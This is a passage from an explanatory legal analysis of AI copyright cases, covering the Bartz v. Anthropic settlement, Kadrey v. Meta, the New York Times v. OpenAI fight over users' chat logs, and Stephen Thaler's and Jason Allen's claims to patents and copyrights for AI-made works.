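| Novel published in 2015, registered in 2018, in LibGen | Yes | It meets all four conditions |
| History published in January 2020, registered in August 2021, in LibGen | No | Registration came after the June 2021 download and more than three months after publication |
| Memoir published in 2005, registered in 2012, in LibGen | No | Registration came after more than five years |
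| Self-published ebook with an ASIN, never registered | No | No registration |
| Registered novel, in Books3 only | No | Alsup refused a Books3 class because many file names were too vague to identify the book |
| Registered novel that Anthropic only bought and scanned | No | The scanning was fair use |
| A nurse's posts about wound care on her own website | No | No ISBN or ASIN, and no registration |

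Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from the two libraries, and the settlement's final list held 482,460 works, or about one for every fifteen files. That ratio overstates how many books were left out, because many files were duplicates. Anthropic had five copies of one of Bartz's novels, for example. But the company's own lawyers had based their damages estimate on five million different books, and by that count the settlement paid for about one in ten.

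The people outside the class include many who write for a living. Alsup noted that some self-published authors never register their work. Others relied on a publisher that failed to register it. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, quotes an author whose publisher had not registered three of her or his books but would still collect half the payment for the two it had registered. Eight Italian publishers asked the court to widen the class. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, refused all such requests in the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She held that people outside the class have no standing to object to a settlement and that their own claims survive it.

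Those claims are worth little in practice. An author who didn't register in time can recover only actual losses, which for one pirated ebook may be close to its price, and can't recover legal fees. The nurse is in an even worse position. She put her posts on the open web, so the ruling on pirate libraries doesn't obviously help her, and the ruling on training hurts her. Alsup mentioned that Anthropic might also have copied book reviews and blog posts that quoted the plaintiffs, but neither side raised any legal issue about that copying, and no one in the case represented the reviewers and bloggers.

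The class resembled the people who brought the suit, established authors whose publishers had registered their books on time. Congress wrote the registration rules, and a class that mixed people who could claim $750 or more a book with people who could claim only the price of an ebook would have been much harder to certify. The makeup of the class therefore doesn't mean the lawyers designed it to exclude poorer writers.

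### The price of a trial

The jury sets statutory damages, which normally start at $750 per work and can fall to $200 if the copier reasonably believed the use was fair. The totals below use the 482,460 books on the final list.

| Award per book | What it represents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Lowest ordinary award, and the most common one | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
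| $30,000 | Highest award without willfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Highest award for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

If Anthropic expected the jury to award either the minimum or the maximum, a chance of about 1.6% of the maximum would have made a trial as expensive, on average, as the settlement. The company had good reason to think the chance was higher. Alsup had already written that it was liable for the pirated copies, so the jury would mainly have decided how much it owed. The jurors would probably have seen the messages in which the co-founder greeted the appearance of PiLiMi with "just in time!" and a colleague answered "zlibrary my beloved", a reference to the pirate site that PiLiMi had copied.

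The company also had to guess the size of the class, because the authors' lawyers did not have to produce their list of books until September 1. If its own figure of five million books had been right, the minimum award would have totaled $3.75 billion and the maximum $750 billion. In his June ruling, Alsup put Claude's revenue at more than $1 billion a year.

Anthropic first tried to avoid a trial. Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025) reported that it had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification of a class of nearly seven million potential claimants. Anthropic (2025) also asked Alsup for permission to appeal the fair use ruling early. On August 11 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to pause the case, again pointing out that the company had kept pirated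 books it no longer planned to train on. Alsup was due to hear the early appeal request on August 28, but the two sides had agreed on terms by then.

The authors had reasons to settle too. The Ninth Circuit already had the full written arguments about the class, and if it had broken up the class, most members would have been left with claims too small to pursue. A jury could have awarded only $750 per work. If it had awarded billions in total, Anthropic would have appealed for years, and judges have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to large classes are constitutional. Martínez-Olguín overruled more than twenty objections that the payment was too low because she thought the objectors had not weighed those risks.

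### Where the money went

The class lawyers' rates ran from $550 to $2,250 an hour, so $3,000 would pay for less than six hours of their work. They expected to spend about 34,000 hours on the case. No author with one or two books could have paid for that, and no lawyer would have taken the case for a share of one author's award.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure would be a windfall and awarded them $101.6 million. That is 3.75 times the value of their hours and about $210 for each book on the list. She also cut the reward for each of the three lead plaintiffs from $50,000 to $15,000. Writer Beware reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed book.

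Owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the listed books by April 2026. Participation in class actions is usually below 10%, by some estimates. All the money left after fees and costs goes to people who filed claims, and none returns to Anthropic.

Authors and publishers normally split each payment equally when the publishing contract is still in force, so an author with one book on the list would receive about $1,560. Many contracts already divide the proceeds of copyright suits this way. Authors still resented the split, because a publisher with thousands of books collects thousands of half shares. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, worth about $21 million to the company at $1,500 each. Some of the largest checks will go to companies like Bloomsbury, which could have afforded its own lawsuit.

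A class action also binds people who do nothing. Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time and kept the right to sue. By April, nobody had filed a claim for about 42,000 works. Unless they opted out, the owners of those works lose the right to sue even if they are never paid. Judge Martínez-Olguín allowed two late opt-outs. One was for the novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, heard about the case from a friend the day after the deadline and then had a stroke. Esquivel told the court that nobody had provided a Spanish translation of the notice. The judge turned down Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, because the administrator had mailed him three notices.

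### What the deal left open

Owners of listed books gave up their claims over Anthropic's collecting and copying of those books before August 25, 2025, including copying for training. They kept their claims over Claude's output and over anything the company does later. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, once it no longer has to preserve them as evidence. It can keep its AI models, and it stated in the settlement that it had not trained any commercially released model on those files. Objectors wanted it to delete models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

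Alsup's ruling on training still stands, but it has not been reviewed on appeal. The authors could have challenged it after a trial, but they gave up that chance by settling. In August 2026, three law firms, two of them acting together, and one class member filed notices of appeal. The firms were disputing fees, and the class member objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, so none of them was asking for a decision on fair use. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* said the deal had closed the case without the precedent the rest of the industry was dreading.

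As a trial court's decision, the ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it gives other AI companies an argument they can reuse. The ruling could persuade fewer judges now that the Third Circuit has refused to treat training as a purpose in itself. However, that case was about Ross's search engine, and the decision doesn't bind federal courts in California.

Alsup's ruling may have been worth more to the industry than the settlement cost Anthropic. When the ruling came out, Authors Alliance pointed its readers to an essay by Matthew Sag that called the company's loss "really a win (for AI)". Under Alsup's reasoning, a company can buy one used copy of each book, scan it and train on it. If used copies cost $15 each, all 482,460 books would cost about $7.2 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic paid. Authors would earn nothing from these purchases, because publishers don't pay royalties on secondhand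 sales. The settlement therefore strongly discourages companies from pirating books but gives them no reason to pay authors for training.

Anthropic's choice looks like the strategy that Marc Galanter expected of repeat players. The company paid to end the part of the case it was losing and kept the ruling it had won. But it had also asked for an early appeal, so it was willing to go to the appeals court. It wanted to avoid a trial over damages before any appeal.

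### Thirteen authors against Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided a similar suit, Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had accused Meta of training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

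The authors had relied on two arguments about harm. They said Llama could repeat passages from their books, but in tests it produced no more than fifty words from any of them. They also said Meta had deprived them of license fees, which Chhabria, like Alsup, refused to count. Chhabria thought their best argument was one they had barely made, that AI can produce so many competing books that people stop buying the human ones. Alsup had dismissed this worry with his comparison to schoolchildren. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, since teaching children to write doesn't let one person produce an endless supply of rival books. He also thought beginners had more to lose than famous authors, whose readers look for them by name.

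The thirteen authors lost because they had offered no real evidence of lost sales. Chhabria stressed that he had not certified a class and that his ruling affected only those thirteen people. Anyone else whose books Meta had used could sue with better evidence, but that would probably require an economist's study of book sales, which costs far more than most authors could hope to win. The writers Chhabria thought most exposed would therefore need a class action, or a guild or publisher to argue for them.

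The judges also disagreed about piracy. In an October 2025 survey of the AI suits, the law firm McKool Smith noted that Chhabria had treated Meta's downloads as part of the training, and so as fair use. If he had heard Bartz and reasoned the same way, the class would probably have had no claim over the pirated library to settle. Both judges sat in the same district, so the payments for nearly half a million books depended partly on which judge got the case. A separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them was still pending that October.

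Authors can benefit when a judge rules before a class is certified, as in Kadrey, because a loss then binds only the people who sued. Bartz settled after certification, which brought money to many people but ended the claims of thousands who never responded.

### Class actions as a way to license

While the AI suits were pending, the law professors Nguyen and Porter argued that class actions may be the best route to what they call "fair licensing". They don't expect Congress or regulators to keep up with AI, and a single artist can't negotiate with a company worth billions. AI companies copied everyone's work in much the same way, which is the kind of conduct class actions were designed for. A class settlement also needs approval from a judge, who can check that working artists get paid, not just bestselling authors. Nguyen and Porter cite the legal scholar Xiyin Tang's finding that earlier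 copyright class actions had prompted new licensing schemes.

Nguyen and Porter admit that licenses can also go wrong, by paying creators token sums and restricting access to knowledge. They would accept a licensing system only if creators can opt out, the AI company can't widen the license on its own, and human authors get credit.

The Bartz settlement supports part of Nguyen and Porter's case. It let members opt out, paid four times the usual minimum and reached authors who would never have sued. But it covers only past copying, so it isn't a license, and it gives nobody credit. Its narrow scope also helped it win approval. Martínez-Olguín contrasted it with the Google Books settlement, which a judge had rejected because it would have released future claims. A license for future training would also have to release future claims. The Google Books judge had suggested including only authors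 who signed up, which is stricter than the right to opt out that Nguyen and Porter propose. A licensing settlement on their terms could therefore be rejected for the same reason.

Another problem with their plan is that companies buy licenses only when they think they might need them. Nguyen and Porter argue that companies do need them, relying on software cases from the 1990s in which the Ninth Circuit held that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy. Those cases establish that training involves copying, which Anthropic barely disputed, but they do much less to answer the fair use defense, on which Alsup and Chhabria both ruled against the authors in their courts. The class in Bartz got its bargaining power from the pirated files, so authors will not have the same power against a later company that buys its books.

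An appeals court decision could change that, and for authors who hope for licenses, the lack of one is the settlement's main drawback. But settling also spared them a risk. If the Ninth Circuit had agreed with Alsup about training, its ruling would have bound the trial courts in California, where many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out, Esquivel among them, have since brought their own suits against Anthropic, so the question may still reach the Ninth Circuit. The settlement also stopped that court from deciding whether a class like this one was proper. For authors who can't sue alone, that decision could matter as much as a ruling on fair use.

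Writers who never registered their work would gain little from either ruling. Even if training without a license became illegal everywhere, they couldn't claim statutory damages or legal fees for work that a company had copied before they registered it. To gain more, they would need Congress to relax the registration rule or a court to approve a license that includes them.

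## The New York Times v. OpenAI: how a copyright suit reached users' private chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train the AI models behind ChatGPT. By late 2026 no judge had decided whether the copying was legal, but the suit had already affected ChatGPT users who had no part in it. For more than four months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep chats that users had deleted. It later had to give the publishers suing it 20 million other conversations.

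Several other news companies, including the Daily News and the Intercept, brought similar suits, and authors brought a proposed class action. A federal trial court in New York is handling the cases together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides disputes over discovery, the exchange of evidence. Stein can overturn her discovery orders only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

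### Why the publishers wanted the chats

The publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles for training and that ChatGPT copies them again when it repeats passages to users. OpenAI has called such repetition "a rare bug". The best evidence is the record of what ChatGPT wrote, which only OpenAI has, so in May 2024 the publishers asked for the chat logs related to their work.

The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were of that kind. But OpenAI has kept tens of billions of chats, and at those rates 20 billion would include between 200,000 and 1.2 million such chats.

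The logs also matter for fair use. If many people read the news through ChatGPT instead of in the newspaper, OpenAI has a weaker argument that it does not harm the publishers' market. If they mostly ask for help with letters and computer code, it has a stronger argument that its use is transformative.

### An order to keep deleted chats

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers complained that these deletions were destroying evidence. Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked its lawyers to consider a hypothetical user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then deleted the chats after hearing about the lawsuit.

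A hypothetical example shows why such users would matter. Suppose 100 chats in every million reproduce an article. If the people behind those chats delete half of them, and everyone else deletes 10% of theirs, only about 56 in every million surviving chats would reproduce an article. A sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying by almost half.

The publishers asked again in May, with figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of chats. Wang (2025) granted the request on May 13 in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, telling OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later Wang refused to reconsider. In June Stein upheld the order, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats to hide infringement, according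 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Nobody had yet measured whether deleted chats differed from the others, and Wang had asked the two sides to look for a way to find out. Her order overrode a very large number of people's decisions to delete their chats because of a plausible guess about a few of them. The best defense of the order is that OpenAI could erase the saved chats later, but nobody could recover chats that had been erased.

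Not every customer was affected. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the accounts the order covered, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) gives the exemptions from the later sample.

| Type of account | Order to keep deleted chats | Sample of 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
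| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Exempt |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Exempt |
| Software developers' access (API) | Covered, unless the customer had a "zero data retention" agreement | Exempt |

People with ordinary personal accounts were the only group that both orders covered. Large employers and universities were exempt from both.

OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI would keep the deleted chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It would also keep saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers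 had named. Most look like news sites, and one belongs to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald.

Suppose someone in the United States with a free account asked ChatGPT about her debts in June 2025 and then deleted the chat. Under the agreement, OpenAI still had to keep a copy. It would no longer have had to if she had been in France, and it would never have had to if she had used her employer's Enterprise account.

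### Two users who asked to be heard

Jason Bramble ran a software consulting company in Florida that used ChatGPT to write source code and draft patent applications. Six days after the May order, he asked to intervene, meaning to join the lawsuit to protect his own interests. Bramble (2025), in *Motion to Intervene by Jason Bramble, President of Spark Innovations Corp*, complained that the order kept outsiders' data without notice or consent and that neither side represented them. He asked Wang to exempt people outside the case, or at least to make OpenAI notify them and let them opt out. She denied his request because a company can appear in court only through a lawyer, and Bramble wasn't one.

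Letting users opt out would have defeated the purpose of the order, since anyone hiding infringement would have done so. Notifying users would not have caused that problem.

Aidan Hunt, another user without a lawyer, filed a two-page motion on June 6. Wang denied it two weeks later because Hunt had not attached a document setting out a legal claim. She also explained why it would have failed anyway, since it was the second such request. She considered it late because the publishers had raised the deletions in a letter to the court in February. To file in time, Hunt would have had to follow the filings in somebody else's copyright suit. She also held that users' privacy was a side issue in a copyright dispute, and that any harm was speculative because she had only told OpenAI to keep the chats, not to disclose them. She rejected Hunt's description of the order as a "nationwide mass surveillance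 program", which was an exaggeration, since OpenAI kept the chats in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open.

Hunt had predicted that an order to disclose chats would come next. Less than five months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. Hunt was only partly right, because the order covered older chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not give the deleted chats to anyone "at this time".

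Wang also observed that nothing suggested OpenAI could not argue the issue itself. OpenAI did argue for users' privacy, at length and with good lawyers, but it also wanted to keep evidence from the publishers, which gave the judges a reason to discount its privacy arguments. In the October agreement, it got rid of a costly continuing duty and accepted that most of the saved chats would be kept. A lawyer for the users might have accepted those terms too, but would at least have asked for the saved chats to be erased by a fixed date.

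### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. The chats came from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then spent months de-identifying them by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the 20 million chats and hand over the relevant ones, while the publishers said it had promised all of them. Wang ruled on November 7 that OpenAI had to hand over all of them whether or not it had promised to. She relied on a suit by music publishers against Anthropic, in which a California judge had ordered the company to produce a sample of five million records. In December she ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million chats to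 the authors.

OpenAI appealed to Stein. In its written objections, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the process did not remove what people had written about their finances, immigration status or health. Removing names can also fail to hide people's identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. Unlike AOL's data, which anyone could see, the ChatGPT logs could go only to the other side's lawyers and experts, under a protective order that limits who may see evidence and how they may use it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the publishers answered that in two years those lawyers and experts had given OpenAI no reason to fear a breach.

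OpenAI also complained of a double standard. It had asked for the Times's own chats with its AI models, but the Times had resisted, partly by citing the legal privilege that protects reporters' sources, and Wang had refused the request. The Times had a recognized privilege and lawyers to assert it, but the 20 million chats could also include privileged material, such as a person's notes for a meeting with an attorney, with nobody there to object.

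OpenAI's most practical objection was that the publishers could get what they needed from far fewer chats. It offered to search the sample for strings of words that matched the publishers' articles and hand over the matches, which the publishers estimated would number between 200 and 1,200. It offered to sort the remaining chats by topic using programs called classifiers, so that nobody outside the company would have to read them.

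#### Why Stein upheld the order

Stein ruled against OpenAI on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding Wang's decisions "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He was therefore reviewing her decisions for serious mistakes, and might have decided differently himself.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he held that a judge does not have to choose the least burdensome way of getting evidence to the other side. He also agreed with Wang that chats that contained no news were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defense depends on how people use ChatGPT. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) lists three safeguards that he thought protected users. Wang had cut the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI had de-identified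 them, and the protective order applied.

OpenAI relied on a 2010 decision by the federal appeals court in New York, which stopped a trial judge from ordering that thousands of wiretapped phone calls be disclosed without first picking out the relevant ones. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls had been secretly recorded, because they had "voluntarily submitted" their chats to OpenAI. This seems the weakest part of his reasoning. People also choose to send their emails through Google, and OpenAI was probably right that no court would order Google to hand over millions of irrelevant emails.

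His point about the defense is much stronger. A company that justifies its product by how the public uses it can't expect the other side to trust its description of that use. OpenAI's proposal would have made the publishers rely on classifiers for that description. Searching for matching words would also have missed answers that closely paraphrased an article.

### When privacy protects the defendant

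A company can use its customers' privacy to keep damaging evidence out of court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists user privacy among the recurring arguments against disclosure and gives this suit as its example.

In a motion filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it could not efficiently search its training data or chat logs, when it could and already had. They say this came out only when Wang ordered the company's witness, Vincent Monaco, to testify a second time. They also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and went on deleting some after the May 2025 order. They objected to the de-identification too, saying OpenAI had removed so much that the logs were "unusable".

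The publishers asked Stein's court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats, to treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work systematically, and to tell the jury so. If the publishers' accusations are true, OpenAI's users have a grievance against the company as well as the publishers, because an honest search in 2024 might have produced a few thousand relevant chats and made the larger orders unnecessary. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

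### What a later plaintiff could use

The authors in the class action got the 20 million chats without filing a motion of their own, because their case was in the same court. Someone who sues elsewhere can't simply ask the Times for a copy, because the protective order covers the logs. Much of what the publishers learned is also secret. The public version of their July motion blacks out the passages describing what Monaco admitted.

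The rulings, unlike the logs, are public, so people can cite them in later cases. The care worker in the earlier example lost a job because a chatbot falsely told a manager that she was a thief. She needs to prove what the chatbot wrote, and the only copy may be on the company's servers. She could cite Stein's ruling to argue that privacy is no reason to refuse her a handful of chats when another court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million. Wang relied on the Anthropic case in a similar way. OpenAI objected that the California judge in that case had never weighed users' privacy, because Anthropic had offered to hand over its sample, but the order still helped the publishers.

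The care worker would find it harder to match the publishers' effort. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences over this evidence, and their lawyers had to fly to San Francisco to inspect training data on OpenAI's laptops in a single room. Judges also weigh the cost of discovery against what is at stake. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, which would come to $8.1 billion if each qualified for the usual minimum award of $750. A judge would allow far less searching in a case over $20,000 in lost wages.

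Evidence can help poorer people if a court opens it to the public. Cen and colleagues describe a 2016 criminal case in which a federal court in New York ordered the disclosure of a DNA analysis program's source code. The code showed that the program left out some of the data, an omission later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt. In 2021 a defendant in New Jersey used that discovery to persuade a court to let him examine the code of a similar program. The New York code had also been under a protective order until the news organization ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift it.

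Unlike source code, chat logs can't be published without exposing people's private lives, so the secrecy that protects ChatGPT's users also keeps the best evidence from later plaintiffs. Stein could reduce the problem by publishing findings about the logs, such as how often ChatGPT repeated articles, without publishing any chats.

The risk to users also extends beyond this suit. Briefly's *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* reports that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned about the May 2025 order as a precedent for other lawsuits. A divorcing spouse or an employer could cite the rulings as easily as the care worker could. They would usually want one identified person's chats, and de-identification can't protect someone whose chats are requested by name.

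### The fair use motions

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein for summary judgment on the main question, arguing that training on news articles and books is fair use. The news companies opposed them in October 2026, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the motions were still undecided on November 2.

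Many outsiders did submit their views on this question. OpenAI quoted twenty of the briefs that supported its position. The Justice Department had told Stein on September 1 that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, and Matthew Sag, who also filed a brief, mostly agreed. Several briefs criticized the theory that AI harms authors by flooding the market with competing work, a theory Judge Chhabria had favored in the suit against Meta.

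Stein must follow the appeals court in New York, which counted lost license fees against Texaco but allowed Google to copy millions of books for a search tool. He is not bound by Chhabria or the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross. Even if he finds that training is fair use, the publishers could still seek a trial over the articles that ChatGPT repeated to its users, and the chat logs would be their main evidence.

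## Stephen Thaler's test cases on AI authors and inventors

Stephen Thaler went to court over who can own what an AI produces, whereas the suits against Ross, Anthropic and OpenAI concerned works that companies copied to train AI. Thaler, a computer scientist who founded Imagination Engines, says his AI systems made two inventions and a picture without a human inventor or artist. He asked patent and copyright offices to record the machines as inventor and author. He sought a ruling, not damages, which makes these clear test cases.

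Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, supplied the legal theory for Thaler's cases and leads the litigation. His academic work had argued that AI output should qualify for patents and copyright, and that applicants should disclose when an AI produced it, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Resources* page. The lawyers who filed the applications, in countries including Canada and Japan, all work without pay, according to the project's *Team* page, so Thaler didn't have to consider whether a claim was worth the legal fees. Patent offices also don't pay applicants to drop their claims, so most of his cases ended in rulings, whereas Bartz v. Anthropic ended in a settlement.

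### An inventor called DABUS

Thaler says his AI system DABUS invented a drinks container with a bumpy surface that is easier to grip, and a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. In 2018 his team applied for patents in the United Kingdom first, because the British patent office can check whether an invention is new and useful before anyone has to name the inventor. The team named DABUS only after both inventions had passed that check, a clever order that left inventorship as the obvious reason to refuse the patents.

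Thaler argued that he, not DABUS, owned its inventions because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a cow also owns its calves. The team eventually filed in 18 jurisdictions. The table gives the main results, mostly from the Artificial Inventor Project's own account on its *Patent* page, last updated in March 2026.

| Where | Result | Reason |
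|---|---|---|
| United States | Lost in 2022 | The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which means a human being |
| United Kingdom | Lost in 2023 | An inventor must be human, and accession doesn't cover ideas |
| Australia | Won before one judge in 2021, then lost on appeal | The appeal judges required a human inventor |
| South Africa | Patent granted in 2021, with DABUS as inventor | The office doesn't examine whether an invention is new |
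| Germany | Sent back to the patent office in 2024 | An inventor must be human, but need only have caused the invention |
| Switzerland | Won in 2025 | Similar to the German reasoning |
| European Patent Office | Lost, and lost again in February 2026 | An AI can't be an inventor, and Thaler could not name himself instead |

The American ruling, Thaler v. Vidal, came from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases nationwide. The judges said they were not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023. That December the UK Supreme Court also ruled against him, but said the result might well have been different if he had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

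Thaler later filed a new European application naming himself as the inventor. The European appeal board had seen no reason why the owner or user of an AI could not do this, but the European Patent Office refused the application. In Britain he argued in 2025 that causing an invention is enough to make someone its inventor, and lost again. That argument has worked in Germany and Switzerland, where the courts still require a human inventor but require less of that person. Thaler has therefore done best mostly in countries that rejected his original claim, that an AI can be an inventor, and accepted a weaker version of it.

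### "Created autonomously by machine"

In May 2019 Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called A Recent Entrance to Paradise. He listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner. He described the work as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had made the picture.

Thaler twice asked for reconsideration, and both times agreed that the picture had no human author in the traditional sense. He argued that the Constitution and the statute did not require one. He also relied on the rule for works made for hire, which treats an employer as the author of what its staff create. The Office replied that he had no contract with the machine.

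He then sued in Washington, D.C., and claimed for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The trial judge held in 2023 that it was too late to make that claim. A court that reviews an agency's decision looks at the facts the agency had, and Thaler had told the Office that no human was involved.

The federal appeals court in Washington affirmed in March 2025. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, noted that the Copyright Act never defines "author" and inferred its meaning from the rest of the statute. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. The author's widow and children can inherit certain rights, an owner needs a signature to transfer the copyright, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. These provisions don't fit machines, which have no heirs, signatures or intentions.

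Millett did not make any one of these a requirement for authorship, since married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law stopped them from owning property. She argued that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human, and that Congress knew when it passed the Act in 1976 that the Copyright Office already required human authors. She added that companies can be "considered" authors because a human being made the work first.

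On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). A refusal sets no precedent, so Millett's ruling binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C. The headline of Webber's (2026) article for marketers, *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*, is therefore wrong. A business that trusted it and copied someone else's AI-assisted picture could find that a human owned part of the picture.

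### The facts Thaler gave away

*Using the Machine*, a post on the law firm Harris Sliwoski's blog, criticized Thaler for saying that the machine had done everything when he could have claimed his own contribution. Kristina Kashtanova had claimed hers in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a 2022 comic book illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office let Kashtanova keep a copyright in the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual images.

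Thaler would have gained less that way, since a single picture has no text or layout to protect. He would also have given up his test case, because if he had claimed to have guided the machine, the judges could have ruled on whether his guidance was enough without reaching the question of machine authorship. He conceded that no human had made the picture, which left them little to decide except whether a machine could be an author.

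The concession also made his case unlike that of most people who use AI. They type a request, reject most of the results, change the wording and perhaps edit the picture, and they think of themselves as the author. Millett wrote that the human authorship rule doesn't stop people from registering work they make with AI, but she didn't decide how much a person has to contribute.

Thaler's last filing might have affected people who never claimed that a machine was the author. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person, which could describe the output of someone who only types prompts. The government's lawyers described the case more narrowly in their *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), as one about an image for which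 the application named no human author. If the Court had taken the case on Abbott's terms and Thaler had lost, the ruling could have applied to many people who use AI but claim authorship themselves.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office asked the public for views on copyright and AI in 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that existing law was adequate. People who use AI as an aid keep their copyright, and they own whatever they created that can still be seen in the result. Prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, at least with the technology generally available at the time. Whether other uses of AI qualify for copyright depends on the facts of each case.

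Suppose a baker types one sentence into an AI image generator, gets a drawing of a loaf for her shop sign, and finds a rival using it. Thaler's loss doesn't decide her claim, because he listed his AI as the author and she says she is the author. But her claim fails under the Copyright Office's view that prompts alone don't make the user an author, unless a court rejects that view. If she had sketched the loaf by hand and asked the AI to color it, she could claim copyright in whatever remains visible of her sketch.

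Jason Allen is asking a court to reject that view. In 2022 his picture Théâtre D'opéra Spatial won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He made it by entering prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, getting four images each time. He picked one of the roughly 2,500 images, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it. Allen says he spent more than 100 hours on the picture, according to the law firm Romano Law.

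Allen's application to the Copyright Office named him as the sole author and didn't mention AI. An examiner learned he had used it because the prize had made national news. The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated. He refused, and sued in Colorado in September 2024. Law360's case tracker, *Allen v. Perlmutter* (2024), notes that in April 2025 he hired the lawyer who represents Thaler.

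Allen compares himself to a photographer, who owns a picture even if luck played a part in it. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government instead compared him to an art collector who describes a painting to an artist and turns down several attempts before accepting one. The collector supplies ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, while the artist makes the painting. As evidence, the government cited twelve images that Midjourney had made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All were green owl-shaped pitchers, but their shape, shade and eyes differed, and the user had chosen none of those details.

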